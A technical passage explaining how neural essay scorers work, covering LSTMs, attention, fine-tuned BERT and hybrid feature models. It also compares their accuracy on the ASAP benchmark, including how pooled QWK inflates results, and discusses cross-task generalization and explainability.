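A neural network starts from the words of the essay, whereas a feature-based program starts from measurements that people chose. The network converts each word into a list of numbers, combines those lists into one list for the whole essay (the latent representation), and computes the score from that list. Nobody specifies what the numbers should mean. Training adjusts the network until its scores come close to the human ratings. Li and Ng describe the aim as giving essays of similar quality similar representations, but in practice "similar quality" means similar ratings, because the ratings are the only information about quality in the training data.

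### A recurrent network, step by step

Taghipour and Ng (2016), in *A Neural Approach to Automated Essay Scoring*, built one of the first scorers without any human-chosen features and tested it on the ASAP essays. Their program first puts the text in lower case, which removes mistakes in capitalization. It then replaces every word outside the 4,000 most common in the training essays with a single "unknown" symbol. Unless a misspelling such as "resson" is common enough to be among those 4,000, the network cannot distinguish it from a rare, well-chosen word. The second version of e-rater, by contrast, counts errors against a student and rare words in the student's favour.

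Each word on the list has a word vector, here 50 numbers that the program looks up in a table. Taghipour and Ng started with vectors that other researchers had computed, in which words with similar uses have similar numbers. Training then keeps adjusting these vectors to improve the predicted scores, whereas latent semantic analysis computes its word vectors once and doesn't change them.

An optional convolution layer combines the vectors of neighbouring words. It joins the vectors of three consecutive words into one list of 150 numbers, multiplies the list by a table of weights and produces a new vector of 50 numbers. It moves along by one word and repeats the calculation with the same weights, so a phrase such as "as you can" gives the same result wherever it occurs. Putting this layer in front of a recurrent layer did not improve accuracy, although the most accurate system averaged the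 scores of ten purely convolutional networks and ten recurrent ones.

A recurrent network processes words in order and carries information forward from each word to the next. Taghipour and Ng got the best results from a type called long short-term memory (LSTM). At each word it updates two lists of 300 numbers, a memory c and a hidden state h, which is the output for that word. Three gates control the update. A gate is a list of numbers between 0 and 1 that multiply other numbers, so a value near 0 blocks information and a value near 1 lets it through. For word number t, with word vector xₜ, the calculations are:

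- forget gate: fₜ = σ(W₁xₜ + U₁hₜ₋₁ + b₁)
- input gate: iₜ = σ(W₂xₜ + U₂hₜ₋₁ + b₂)
- output gate: oₜ = σ(W₃xₜ + U₃hₜ₋₁ + b₃)
- candidate for the memory: gₜ = tanh(W₄xₜ + U₄hₜ₋₁ + b₄)
- new memory: cₜ = fₜ ∘ cₜ₋₁ + iₜ ∘ gₜ
- new hidden state: hₜ = oₜ ∘ tanh(cₜ)

Training sets the weights in every W, U and b. The sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), converts any number to one between 0 and 1, and tanh converts it to one between −1 and 1. The symbol ∘ means multiplying two lists number by number.

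If one number in the memory is 0.5, the forget gate is 0.9, the input gate is 0.2 and the candidate is −1, the new value is 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.2 × (−1) = 0.25. With an output gate of 0.8, the hidden state is 0.8 × tanh(0.25), or about 0.20. When the forget gate stays close to 1, a word near the start of an essay can still affect the hidden state much later.

The LSTM produces one hidden state per word. The model averages them, takes a weighted sum of the result and applies the sigmoid again. Suppose an essay has only three words, and each hidden state has two numbers instead of 300:

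- hidden states: (0.2, 0.6), (0.4, 0.2) and (0.6, 0.4)
- average: (0.4, 0.4)
- weighted sum, with weights (2, 1) and a bias of −0.2: 2 × 0.4 + 1 × 0.4 − 0.2 = 1.0
- sigmoid: 1/(1 + e⁻¹) = 0.73
- score on a scale from 1 to 6: 1 + 5 × 0.73 = 4.7

The weighted sum has the same form as Page's regression. Page knew that one of his numbers was essay length and another was the count of spelling errors, whereas the 300 numbers here have no names.

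### Training by squared error

If a human gave the toy essay a 4, which is 0.6 on the scale from 0 to 1, the squared error is (0.73 − 0.6)² = 0.017. The program calculates how a small change in each weight would affect this error, then moves each weight slightly in the direction that reduces it. In the simplest kind of step, each weight moves by exactly the slope of the error. One such step changes the weights to (1.98, 0.98) and the bias to −0.25, which lowers the predicted score from 4.66 to 4.59. The same calculation continues back through the LSTM to the word vectors, so every part of the network changes together. Taghipour and Ng went through the training essays 50 times and kept the version with the highest QWK on a separate set of essays.

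At these settings the network has about 620,000 adjustable numbers (200,000 in the word vectors, 421,200 in the LSTM and 301 in the final layer), compared with 31 in Page's regression. Each ASAP writing task has at most about 1,100 training essays, so many different sets of values would fit them. To keep the network from memorising the essays, Taghipour and Ng used dropout, which switches off a random half of certain values at each training step.

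The network learns what distinguishes a 4 from a 5 from scored examples alone. It receives neither the rubric nor the question that the students were answering. Many other neural scorers also leave out the question, an omission that Li and Ng find ironic.

### What happens to length

Averaging does not by itself reward length, though the network as a whole still might. If a longer essay produced the same three hidden states twice, the average would still be (0.4, 0.4) and the score would still be 4.7, whereas adding the states would double both numbers.

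Taghipour and Ng recorded the predicted score after each word of an essay. They found that the network gave a very low score to every text of fewer than 50 words, regardless of content. Beyond that length, the scores of good and bad essays began to separate.

They do not say how the hidden states carry this information. The equations would allow part of the memory to work as a counter, though no one has found one in this network. Suppose that for one number in the memory all three gates stay close to 1 and the candidate is always 0.01. That number grows by 0.01 with every word, and the hidden state after t words is tanh(0.01t). Its average is 0.24 over an essay of 50 words, 0.44 over 100 words and 0.80 over 350 words, so a single positive weight in the final layer would be enough to give longer essays higher scores. A simpler possibility is that the first few dozen hidden states may differ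 from later ones because the memory starts out empty, and these early states make up a larger share of a short essay's average.

A low score for a 40-word response is reasonable under most rubrics. But scores may keep rising with length when quality does not, which would make them less valid. Tracking scores word by word doesn't show whether this happens, because a longer text usually also has more content.

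### Word vectors that learn from scores

Earlier in the same year, Alikaniotis, Yannakoudakis and Rei (2016), in *Automatic Text Scoring Using Neural Networks*, used the essay scores to shape the word vectors before feeding them to the LSTM. They began with a standard method for learning vectors from context. It takes a short window of words from an essay, nine in their best model, and makes corrupted copies by replacing one word with a random one. A small network gives each window a number and is trained to make the genuine window's number at least 1 higher than a corrupted one's. Words that appear in the same contexts end up with similar vectors, so the misspellings "copmuter" and "labtop" end up close to "computer" and "laptop".

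Alikaniotis and colleagues then gave the small network a second output, which predicts the score of the essay that the window came from. Training minimises a mixture of two errors:

total loss = α × context loss + (1 − α) × score loss

The context loss is 1 plus the number for the corrupted window minus the number for the genuine one, or zero if the result is negative. The score loss is the squared error of the predicted score. If the genuine window gets 1.4 and the corrupted one 0.9, the context loss is 0.5. If the network predicts a 5 for an essay that earned a 3, the score loss is 4. With α = 0.1, the total is 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 4 = 3.65. Their search for good settings consistently selected an α of 0.1, which gives the score loss nine times the weight of the context loss.

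Because "copmuter" tends to occur in low-scoring essays, giving it the same vector as "computer" makes the score predictions worse. Training therefore moves their vectors apart, while the context loss keeps them somewhat similar. Words such as "is" and "to" occur at every score level, so they help little in predicting the score.

An LSTM then processes these vectors, and the model uses only its last hidden state instead of an average. The best version runs the LSTM forward and backward and uses the last state from each pass. It used ten numbers for each direction, the smallest size the search considered. Perhaps so few were enough because the word vectors already contained much of the information about scores.

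This model treats each word as an indivisible unit and has no access to its letters, so it cannot represent the fact that "copmuter" is "computer" with two letters swapped. It has learned to associate that particular string with low scores, rather than learned to spell. It would form the same association with a correctly spelled word that weaker writers happened to prefer. If a misspelling never occurred in the training essays, the model would have no learned association between it and low scores, however bad the misspelling was. Inserting new misspellings into good essays, along with rare but correct words for comparison, could test this. A model that had learned spelling would lower the score only for the misspellings.

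A word can also predict a high score because of the task's scoring scale rather than the quality of the writing. Alikaniotis and colleagues trained one model on all eight ASAP tasks together, apparently on their original scales. An ordinary essay on the 0-to-60 task might score 36, while the best possible essay on some other tasks scores 3. A word that is common only on the 0-to-60 task would then get a "high-scoring" vector, and the model could greatly reduce its error just by recognising which question the student was answering.

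The same pooling weakens their check on length. They found a correlation of only 0.3 between human scores and essay length and concluded that length had no strong effect. That correlation combines scores from scales that can't be compared, and because it uses human scores, it doesn't show how much the network relied on length.

### Sentences, attention and coherence

Both of these models treat an essay as one long string of words. In *Automatic Features for Essay Scoring*, Dong and Zhang (2016) built a two-level network instead. A convolution over windows of five words produces a vector for each sentence, and a second convolution over windows of three sentences produces a vector for the essay. At each level the network keeps both the largest and the average value of every output. The largest value shows whether a pattern occurs strongly anywhere, and the average shows how typical that pattern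 is.

A year later, Dong, Zhang and Yang kept the convolution within sentences but used an LSTM to combine the sentences (*Attention-based Recurrent Convolutional Neural Network for Automatic Essay Scoring*, 2017). An essay of 350 words might have 20 sentences, so the LSTM carries information across 20 steps instead of 350. The change helped most on the task with the longest essays.

They also replaced the plain average with attention, which is a weighted average whose weights depend on the content. A small network gives each hidden state h a relevance value, q · tanh(Wh + b), where training sets q, W and b. The softmax function then turns the relevance values r into positive weights that add up to 1:

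weight of state j = exp(rⱼ) / Σ exp(rₖ)

If the three hidden states of the toy essay have relevance values of 0, 0 and 1, their weights are 0.21, 0.21 and 0.58. The essay's representation changes from (0.4, 0.4) to (0.47, 0.40), and its score rises from 4.7 to 4.8. No human marks which sentences are important, so the network learns to give a sentence a large weight if that helps to predict the rating. Attention had only a small advantage over averaging. When Taghipour and Ng tried attention over single words, it did slightly worse than averaging.

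Tay, Phan and colleagues (2017), in *SKIPFLOW*, tried to measure an essay's coherence by comparing pairs of LSTM hidden states a fixed distance apart, such as 50 or 100 words. In the simpler version, the comparison of states a and b is aᵀMb, where M is a table of weights learned in training. If M leaves the numbers unchanged, comparing the first and third states of the toy essay gives 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.36. A more elaborate version uses several such tables and maps the result to a value between 0 and 1. The model appends the results, which they call "neural coherence features", to the averaged essay vector and computes the score from both.

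Although the comparisons are named for coherence, the method doesn't establish that they measure it. Training uses no coherence ratings and reduces only the error in the overall score, so the comparisons will reflect any relation between distant parts of an essay that helps to predict ratings. Tay and colleagues also suggest that the model predicts better because the comparisons give the final layers access to earlier hidden states, which makes up for the LSTM's limited memory. Essay length may contribute too. The program pads every essay to the length of the longest one, so the later comparisons in a short essay probably fall within the padding and could indicate where the text ended. The improvement in prediction doesn't show which of these explanations are correct.

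### Fine-tuned transformers

All these networks have to learn how sentences and essays work from a few hundred or a few thousand scored examples. Since about 2019, researchers have more often started from a transformer, a type of network that has already learned a great deal from unscored text.

A transformer first splits the text into tokens. It keeps common words whole and splits others into pieces. Ludwig, Mayer and colleagues (2021), in *Automated Essay Scoring Using Transformer Models*, give the example of "clearly", which becomes "clear" and "ly". A misspelling such as "copmuter" would probably be split into several fragments instead of becoming an "unknown" symbol. Odd sequences of fragments therefore give the network some evidence of an error, even when the misspelling was not in its training data.

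Each layer of a transformer then updates every token's vector by self-attention. The layer computes three new vectors for each token: a query, a key and a value. To update one token, it multiplies that token's query with the key of every token in the text, number by number, and adds up the products. It divides each total by √d, where d is the length of the vectors, turns the results into weights with the softmax function, and uses the weights to average the values. For the whole text at once,

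Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

If d is 4 and a token's totals with three keys are 4, 2 and 0, dividing by √d gives 2, 1 and 0, and the weights are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Attention connects any two tokens in a single step, so a "not" can directly change the vector of a distant word it applies to. An LSTM passes that information through every word in between. The model also adds a vector for each token's position, because attention alone ignores word order. Unlike latent semantic analysis, the model can therefore tell "the dog bit the man" from "the man bit the dog".

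BERT, which Google released in 2018, is the transformer that essay researchers used first and most. Its smaller version has 12 layers and 110 million adjustable numbers. Google pretrained BERT on more than three billion words by training it to predict hidden words and whether one sentence followed another. To score essays, developers put a special token in front of each one. The token's vector in the last layer, a list of 768 numbers, can include information from the whole text and is used to represent the essay. A weighted sum and a sigmoid turn this vector into a score, as in the toy example. Developers then fine-tune the model by continuing its training on scored essays.

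Pretraining makes it more plausible that a scorer could respond to an essay's meaning or argument, because the network already has information about how words and sentences relate. But fine-tuning trains it only to predict ratings. If length and vocabulary predict ratings well, training doesn't require the network to use meaning or argument.

BERT also accepts at most 512 tokens. Yang, Cao and colleagues (2020), in *Enhancing Automated Essay Scoring Performance via Fine-tuning Pre-trained Language Models*, cut off the rest of any longer essay. On three of the eight ASAP tasks, at least a tenth of the essays exceed the limit, and on one of those tasks the average essay is about 650 words long. The conclusion of an essay over the limit cannot affect its score, because the network never receives it.

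Yang and colleagues named their system R²BERT after its two training losses, regression and ranking. The regression loss is the usual squared error. For the ranking loss, the program takes a batch of 16 essays and converts their scores into probabilities that each essay is the best of the batch. It does this once with the predicted scores and once with the human ones, and penalises the difference. The total is

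loss = τ × regression loss + (1 − τ) × ranking loss

where τ rises from about 0.000001 in the first of 30 passes through the data to 0.5 halfway and nearly 1 at the end. Training therefore concentrates first on the order of the essays and later on their exact scores. Since both losses use the same ratings, the ranking loss adds no evidence about what makes an essay good. It changes which errors training corrects first.

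In *On the Use of BERT for Automated Essay Scoring*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2022) used two copies of BERT to work around the length limit. The first copy processes the start of the essay and produces two vectors, one from the special token and one made by taking the largest value at each position across all the token vectors. The second copy processes the essay in segments, and an LSTM with attention combines the segments. The final score is the sum of the scores computed from these parts. Wang and colleagues trained only the last of BERT's 12 layers, which they considered the most closely related to the task. Because scored essays were scarce, they first trained the model on essays from outside the task.

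They too combined several losses, including one for the order of essays and one for the general pattern of scores in a batch, on the grounds that these losses imitate how teachers think when marking a class's work. The resemblance is loose, because a loss compares finished scores with ratings. It doesn't specify how the network should arrive at those scores, so it can't make the scoring process more like a teacher's.

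DeBERTa is a later transformer from Microsoft that researchers also fine-tune for essay scoring. It uses separate vectors for each token's content and position, and its attention depends on the distance between tokens. It still converts the essay's vector into a score in the same way.

### Scoring several traits together

Li and Ng describe three simple ways to turn a holistic scorer into a trait scorer. A developer can attach an output layer for each trait to one essay vector, or make a copy of the network for each trait and let the copies share a layer. The third way also uses the predicted trait scores to calculate the holistic score, which is roughly what many people imagine raters do.

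Do, Kim and Lee (2024), in *Autoregressive Score Generation for Multi-trait Essay Scoring*, fine-tuned T5, a transformer that turns one text into another, to write a line of trait names and scores. The line begins with traits that few ASAP tasks use, such as voice and style, and ends with content and the overall score. Each score depends on the essay and on all the scores already written. Reversing the order of the traits made the predictions slightly worse. A single model covers all eight tasks, and its input includes the task number but not the question itself.

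When a model scores traits in a fixed sequence, only the later traits can benefit from the earlier ones. Li and Ng (2025) therefore linked every trait to every other in *Graph-Based Multi-Trait Essay Scoring*. Each trait is a point in a network and has its own vector. Other points hold BERT's representation of the essay and a selection of human-chosen features. Two rounds of attention update each trait's vector using the points linked to it, and a final layer turns the vector into a score. Removing the links between traits slightly reduced agreement with the human trait scores.

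The links help because human trait scores rise and fall together. In the data that Li and Ng used, scores for sentence fluency and for conventions such as spelling and grammar correlate at 0.89. Li and Ng suggest that faulty grammar makes sentences hard to follow, which would really connect the two abilities. Raters might also form a general impression of an essay and let it influence every trait score. A joint model would learn the correlation whatever its cause. Its score for organization could then depend partly on grammar, which would mislead a student who writes grammatical sentences in a confused order. Accurate trait scores are therefore weaker evidence than they seem that a model has detected the trait.

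Li and Ng acknowledge that their model has no access to the rubrics. On the sentence fluency scale, a score of 5 requires an "easy" flow and a 6 requires an "effective" one, and the model has to learn that distinction from the scores of the training essays. They think the features they gave the model are far from able to express it.

### Putting human-chosen features back

The features that neural networks were meant to replace have returned in hybrid models. Uto, Xie and Ueno (2020), in *Neural Automated Essay Scoring Incorporating Handcrafted Features*, attached 25 of them to the end of the essay's learned vector, just before the final layer. With h for the learned vector and f for the features, the final calculation becomes

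score = σ(w · h + v · f + b)

which adds only 25 weights, those in v. The features include the numbers of words, sentences, commas, nouns and spelling errors, along with ten readability measures. The program standardizes each one, as e-rater does.

This gives the model back the information about length that averaging removes. Suppose the toy essay is one standard deviation longer than average and the weight for the number of words is 0.3. The weighted sum rises from 1.0 to 1.3, and the score from 4.7 to 4.9. Uto and colleagues found that the features improved every network they tried. LSTMs that used only the last hidden state gained most on the tasks with the longest essays, which suggests that simple counts restored information that the last state had lost.

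The 25 weights are much less informative than Page's table, because each one measures what a feature adds to the rest of the model, which now includes several hundred unnamed numbers. If the learned vector already contains information about length, the weight for the number of words could be close to zero even when the model's scores depend heavily on length.

*Automated Essay Scoring and Language Certification* (2026), which deals with tests of French, calls this design the most common hybrid and compares it with others. One alternative fine-tunes a transformer first, then feeds its predictions and the features into a separate statistical model. Another trains the network to predict both the features and the score, so the features shape the learned representation but are not used to calculate the final score. *ICLE++* (2026) extends the design of Uto and colleagues to trait scores, either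 by adding an output for each trait or by predicting the traits first and computing the holistic score from them.

A hybrid can also supply information that the network never receives. The scorer in *Cost-efficient generative AI summarization for scalable automated essay scoring in educational assessment* (2026) computes its vector from an AI-written summary of the essay. The summary probably lacks the essay's spelling mistakes and clumsy sentences, so the scorer also measures 22 features of the original text, including the rate of spelling errors and the number of grammatical errors. But the summary may also make a muddled argument look orderly, which a count of errors would not reveal.

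## How much accuracy did learned representations add?

In 2016, neural networks that learned their own representation of an essay clearly beat a good feature-based program on the ASAP data. The margin shrank or disappeared against stronger feature-based models. On writing tasks that were not in the training data, a model that used only human-chosen features did at least as well as the complex networks of its time.

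### The first results on ASAP

Taghipour and Ng compared their networks with EASE, an open-source program that came third among 154 teams in the ASAP competition. EASE measures length, parts of speech, word overlap with the question, and short word sequences, then uses regression to turn these measurements into a score. The table gives each program's QWK with the official scores, using the better of two regression methods for EASE and the average of 20 networks for the neural system. The last column gives the QWK between the two human raters.

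| Writing task | Average words | Score range | EASE | 20 networks | Gain | Two raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, persuasive | 350 | 2–12 | 0.761 | 0.821 | 0.060 | 0.721 |
| 2, persuasive | 350 | 1–6 | 0.606 | 0.688 | 0.082 | 0.812 |
| 3, response to a text | 150 | 0–3 | 0.621 | 0.694 | 0.073 | 0.769 |
| 4, response to a text | 150 | 0–3 | 0.742 | 0.805 | 0.063 | 0.851 |
| 5, response to a text | 150 | 0–4 | 0.784 | 0.807 | 0.023 | 0.753 |
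| 6, response to a text | 150 | 0–4 | 0.775 | 0.819 | 0.044 | 0.776 |
| 7, narrative | 250 | 0–30 | 0.730 | 0.808 | 0.078 | 0.720 |
| 8, narrative | 650 | 0–60 | 0.617 | 0.644 | 0.027 | 0.627 |
| Mean | | | 0.705 | 0.761 | 0.056 | 0.754 |

On average, the networks reduced the ratio of observed to chance disagreement from 0.295 to 0.239, or by about a fifth. They gained most on tasks 2, 7 and 3 and least on tasks 5 and 8. These differences don't correspond to essay type or length, so it's hard to tell from them which qualities of writing the networks detected better than EASE did.

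Task 8 has the longest essays and the fewest, 723. A single LSTM reached a QWK of 0.594 there, lower than EASE, while a single convolutional network reached 0.687. Perhaps the LSTM had trouble carrying information across 650 words or needed more training essays.

On average, the networks agreed with each rater less closely than the raters agreed with each other, scoring 0.717 and 0.710 against the two raters, compared with 0.754 between them. The networks' mean of 0.761 against the official scores does not show that they matched human readers, because the official scores draw on both raters, which removes some of the random error in each one's ratings. The networks agreed with each rater better than the raters agreed with each other on tasks 1 and 7, but on task 2 they reached only about 0.69, compared with 0.81 between the raters.

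Some of the gain came from averaging many networks rather than from learned representations. The best single network, an LSTM, had a mean QWK of 0.746, so averaging added 0.015, more than a quarter of the total gain. EASE did not use such averaging. Of the eight single-network designs that Taghipour and Ng tested, four scored below EASE. One of these, an LSTM that used only its last hidden state, scored 0.540.

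### Why pooled results look so good

Alikaniotis and colleagues reported a much larger gain in the same year. Their best network had a QWK of 0.96, compared with 0.75 for a support vector machine (a standard statistical method) using human-chosen features. However, they tested both models on a fifth of the essays, drawn from all eight tasks, and calculated a single QWK for the whole set without converting the tasks' scores to a common scale.

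A small example shows what this does to QWK. Suppose that one task has equal numbers of essays with scores of 1, 2 and 3, and that a second task with just as many essays has equal numbers with scores of 30, 35 and 40. A program gives every essay on the first task a 2 and every essay on the second a 35. Within each task its QWK is 0, because it cannot distinguish a good essay from a bad one. For the pooled essays,

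- average squared disagreement on the first task = (1 + 0 + 1) / 3 = 0.67
- average squared disagreement on the second task = (25 + 0 + 25) / 3 = 16.67
- average over both tasks = 8.67
- average if human and machine scores were paired at random = 553
- QWK = 1 − 8.67/553 = 0.98

The program gets a nearly perfect result just by identifying which question the student was answering. Pairing scores at random would often match a 2 with a 35, so the disagreement expected by chance is very large, and any error within a single question is small by comparison.

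Taghipour and Ng demonstrated the effect on real essays. Their LSTM had a mean QWK of 0.746 when they calculated it separately for each task, but 0.987 when they used the same data split as Alikaniotis and colleagues and the same pooled calculation. More than 55% of those test essays are scored from 0 to 3 or 0 to 4, so even the worst possible error on them is small compared with a range of 60 points. Taghipour and Ng's program also converts each prediction to the scale of the essay's own task, so it could never give a 40 to an essay with a maximum score of 3.

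Pooling affects both the 0.96 and the 0.75, but not necessarily equally, because the support vector machine had less information about which task an essay belonged to. Alikaniotis and colleagues replaced content words such as nouns and verbs in its word sequences with their parts of speech, and they scaled its inputs to reduce the influence of length. Both topic and length would have helped to identify the 0-to-60 task. The machine still had sequences of up to three letters, which carry some information about topic. The gap between the two models could therefore reflect better recognition of the task, better judgment of the writing, or both. Only separate results for each task could show which.

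### Does fine-tuning BERT repay its cost?

EASE was a good feature-based program but not the best available. In *Should You Fine-Tune BERT for Automated Essay Scoring?* (2020), Mayfield and Black compared transformers with a wider range of alternatives. They used only ASAP tasks 2 to 6 because the other three have scales of ten or more points, which they considered unrepresentative of essay scoring.

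Their own simple model used n-grams, which are short sequences of words, letters or parts of speech. The program records which n-grams an essay contains, considering only those that occur at least five times in the training essays. A Naive Bayes classifier then treats the n-grams as independent and multiplies the probabilities of these observations at each score level. The table includes this model, one of the BERT versions they fine-tuned, and earlier results they collected. The means are over the five tasks.

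| Scorer | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 | Task 5 | Task 6 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two human raters | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.85 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| Best industry result, 2012 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| N-grams with ordinal regression, 2017 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.78 |
| N-grams with Naive Bayes | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.76 |
| Taghipour and Ng's networks, 2016 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.76 |
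| Fine-tuned BERT | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.75 |

On each task, Mayfield and Black's best neural model scored between 0.05 below and 0.04 above the Naive Bayes model. The worst result was on task 2, where BERT's 512-token limit cut off some of the longer essays. The industry figures come from the original 2012 study, so they aren't strictly comparable with the others, but on three of the five tasks no published result had exceeded them by 2020.

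BERT also took longer to train. The whole experiment took roughly 30 to 100 times as long with fully fine-tuned BERT (3,148 to 11,519 seconds) as with n-grams (111 seconds). Mayfield and Black concluded that there was little reason to use transformers for scoring alone.

The time they measured covers 25 models, one for each combination of five tasks and five divisions of the data, so each BERT model took about two to eight minutes on a rented graphics processor. The rental cost is trivial for a testing programme that pays people to rate essays, though it could matter to a school without suitable hardware. The small gain in accuracy supports their argument better, but it depends on how well they tuned BERT, and they said that more careful tuning would improve their results. Yang and colleagues' R²BERT, published the same year, reached a mean QWK of 0.794 over all eight tasks, 0.033 above the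 2016 networks.

The n-gram results also give little support for measuring writing with human-chosen features. The weight of any n-gram can be read, but thousands of weights for words and letter sequences do not measure organization or argument. Four of the five tasks ask students to respond to a text, so essays that use the right words from the text probably tend to score higher. A model can use that pattern without any information about how the student connects those words.

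### Recent results

Progress on ASAP since then has been slow. Li and Ng's 2025 graph-based model reached a QWK of 0.771 for holistic scores on the same data splits that Taghipour and Ng had used. In the same comparison, Dong and colleagues' 2017 LSTM with attention reached 0.750. The graph-based model matched the official score exactly on 55% of the essays and came within one point on 88%. It also predicts trait scores, so it is not directly comparable with R²BERT, which predicts only the holistic score.

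That difference of 0.021 over eight years is smaller than the error that can come from rerunning a single model. A rival system by SeongYeub Chu and colleagues had a published holistic QWK of 0.755, but Li and Ng got 0.729 when they ran its code according to the instructions. A lead of 0.01 or 0.02 on ASAP is therefore weak evidence that one design is better than another.

Newer language models did not help either. When Li and Ng replaced BERT with each of four newer models that rank highly on a general test of text representations, the holistic QWK fell to between 0.738 and 0.755. A representation that does better on other tasks does not necessarily predict essay ratings better.

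A second Kaggle competition, in 2024, supplied a larger and more uniform set of 24,000 argumentative essays. All were scored on a single scale from 1 to 6, and participants could train on 17,307 of them. In *Empirical Comparison of Encoder-Based Language Models and Feature-Based Supervised Machine Learning Approaches*, Wang, Hua and colleagues (2026) used these data to compare fine-tuned transformers with a model built on text features. The features included the lengths of words, sentences and paragraphs, spelling errors, and counts of individual words. The feature-based model combined three programs' predictions by voting. Two of the programs used gradient boosting, which builds a long series of small decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it. The third was a neural network.

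| Model | QWK on 1,731 held-out essays | QWK on Kaggle's hidden essays |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.760 | 0.767 |
| RoBERTa, a later version of BERT | 0.760 | 0.793 |
| DeBERTa | 0.790 | 0.784 |
| Six transformers' representations combined | 0.815 | 0.807 |
| Text features, three programs voting | 0.822 | 0.840 |

The features clearly beat each single transformer, but the comparison favours the features because it matches the combined vote of three programs against one network with little tuning. Wang and colleagues trained each transformer for only three passes through the data and cut essays off at 512 tokens, a limit that roughly one essay in six exceeded. But truncation is probably not the main reason for the gap, since transformers that accept 4,096 tokens did no better.

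The combined transformers are a fairer comparison, and their QWK came within 0.007 of the features' on the held-out essays. If QWK is treated as a correlation, a value of 0.82 on 1,731 essays has a standard error of about 0.008, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

The top five entries on the competition's public leaderboard scored between 0.827 and 0.833. These scores may not be comparable with the 0.840 for text features, because Kaggle usually divides its hidden essays into a public and a private part, and the figures may come from different parts. The second-place entry used both approaches, combining the votes of five models based on DeBERTa and adding counts of words, sentences and spelling errors. Learned representations were therefore useful at the top of this competition, but there is no sign that they made simple measurements redundant.

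### Essays on a new writing task

All these comparisons test a model on essays that answer the same questions it was trained on. A new question has no scored essays, and having experts score several hundred takes time and money. Cross-task scoring is meant to avoid this by training a model on essays from old questions and applying it to a new one. Li and Ng report that models trained on one question often score essays on another considerably less accurately.

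*Prompt Agnostic Essay Scorer* (2020) attributes much of the problem to the word vectors that make neural networks accurate on familiar tasks. A network trained on the letters about computers can learn that essays mentioning "research" or "coordination" tend to earn higher scores. That association helps with other letters about computers but is useless or misleading for a story about patience. Error counts and sentence length mean much the same thing from one task to the next.

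Developers of cross-task scorers therefore combined learned representations with features that don't depend on the topic. In *Conundrums in Cross-Prompt Automated Essay Scoring* (2024), Li and Ng tested whether the learned part was necessary by feeding only human-chosen features into a simple neural network. On ASAP, this model matched or beat the best networks of the time, which were more complex.

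The same features did much worse on familiar tasks. Li and Ng took a selection of the 1,535 features from that study for their graph-based model, which scores new essays on the tasks it was trained on. They then removed parts of the model to see how much each contributed:

| Input to the graph-based model | Holistic QWK, same writing tasks |
|---|---|
| BERT's representation and features | 0.771 |
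| BERT's representation only | 0.763 |
| Features only | 0.655 |

On familiar tasks, the learned representation supplied nearly all the accuracy, and the features added 0.008. On unfamiliar tasks, a model without the representation was no less accurate. The two experiments used different networks, so the comparison is only a rough guide, but it suggests that much of what a network learns from scored essays is about the particular question rather than good writing in general. The EASE results also suggest this, since its mean of 0.705 is higher than the 0.655 for features alone, and its word sequences, unlike the features from the 2024 study, can record the vocabulary of a particular task.

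Knowledge specific to one essay question may help in judging quality. Li and Ng give the example of an essay on whether to abolish capital punishment, where a scorer has to tell persuasive arguments on that subject from unpersuasive ones. Human raters also use knowledge of the topic. The loss of accuracy on new tasks therefore can't show whether a network had learned which arguments were good or only which words tended to accompany high scores.

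ASAP is also a hard test of whether learned representations generalize to new tasks. Researchers normally train on seven of its eight tasks, test on the other, and repeat until they have tested on every task. Seven tasks may be too few for a network to separate what good essays have in common from what is peculiar to each topic, whereas people who design features by hand have already made that separation. The training tasks may also differ in kind from the test task. A model might learn from persuasive letters and responses to a text, scored on several rubrics, and then have to score a narrative on a different rubric. Li and Ng doubt that this arrangement makes sense, particularly as most models are given neither the new question nor its rubric. A dataset with dozens of tasks of one type and a common rubric would be a better test.

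Li and Ng (2026) write in *Cross-Prompt Automated Essay Scoring of Multiple Traits* that there has been little research on why the best cross-task models succeed. They also tested transductive learning, in which a model trains with the unscored essays from the new task. This suits a teacher who has a class's essays but no scores yet.

Some newer systems make it harder to say which approach is ahead, because they use neural networks to produce features that a person can read. Eltanbouly, Albatarni and Elsayed (2025) had a large language model turn the rubric for each trait into a list of questions, then answer those questions for every essay. A simple regression combined the answers with general measures of writing quality and features of the particular task. The system set a new record for cross-task trait scoring.

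### Has the field overfitted ASAP?

A whole field can overfit a benchmark, because researchers who keep testing on the same essays tend to publish the designs that happen to do well on them. The ASAP benchmark has been vulnerable to this since 2012. Li and Ng ask whether models that do well on ASAP would do equally well on other essays, and they note that few researchers have analysed the data closely enough to say.

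American students in grades 7 to 10 wrote the essays, and most were probably native speakers of English. Many people who take standardized tests are still learning English, and their errors vary with their first language. A network trained on few such errors may not score these test-takers' essays well. Li and Ng recommend that researchers test every model on at least one other set of essays, preferably by writers with different first languages or by students who had no time limit.

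The time limit matters because students who write more in a timed test tend to get higher scores, so essay length gives a model an easy way to match the raters' scores. Length would help much less with homework essays that all had to be 500 to 600 words.

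## Can anyone tell why a neural scorer gave the score it did?

Researchers can only partly explain why a neural scorer gave a particular score. They can closely reproduce some neural scorers' output from named features, but this doesn't show how the network itself calculated the score. The few studies that look inside language models as they process essays have found a good deal of information about writing quality there, but much less evidence that the models apply each scoring criterion separately.

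### Three things called transparency

People who call for a "transparent" scorer can mean three things. The first is access, where the developer publishes the program and its weights or at least lets outsiders run it. The second is a readable calculation, such as Page's regression, in which every number that goes into the score has a name. The third is an after-the-fact account, where someone studies a finished model and describes what its scores seem to depend on.

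Access to a network's weights explains little by itself about why an essay got its score. Taghipour and Ng's network has about 620,000 of these adjustable numbers, and someone who had all of them would still not know whether it gives higher scores for good organization. But the level of access determines which tests outsiders can run. Anyone who can submit essays and get scores back can build an after-the-fact explanation of the scores, while methods that use gradients or internal states also require the weights.

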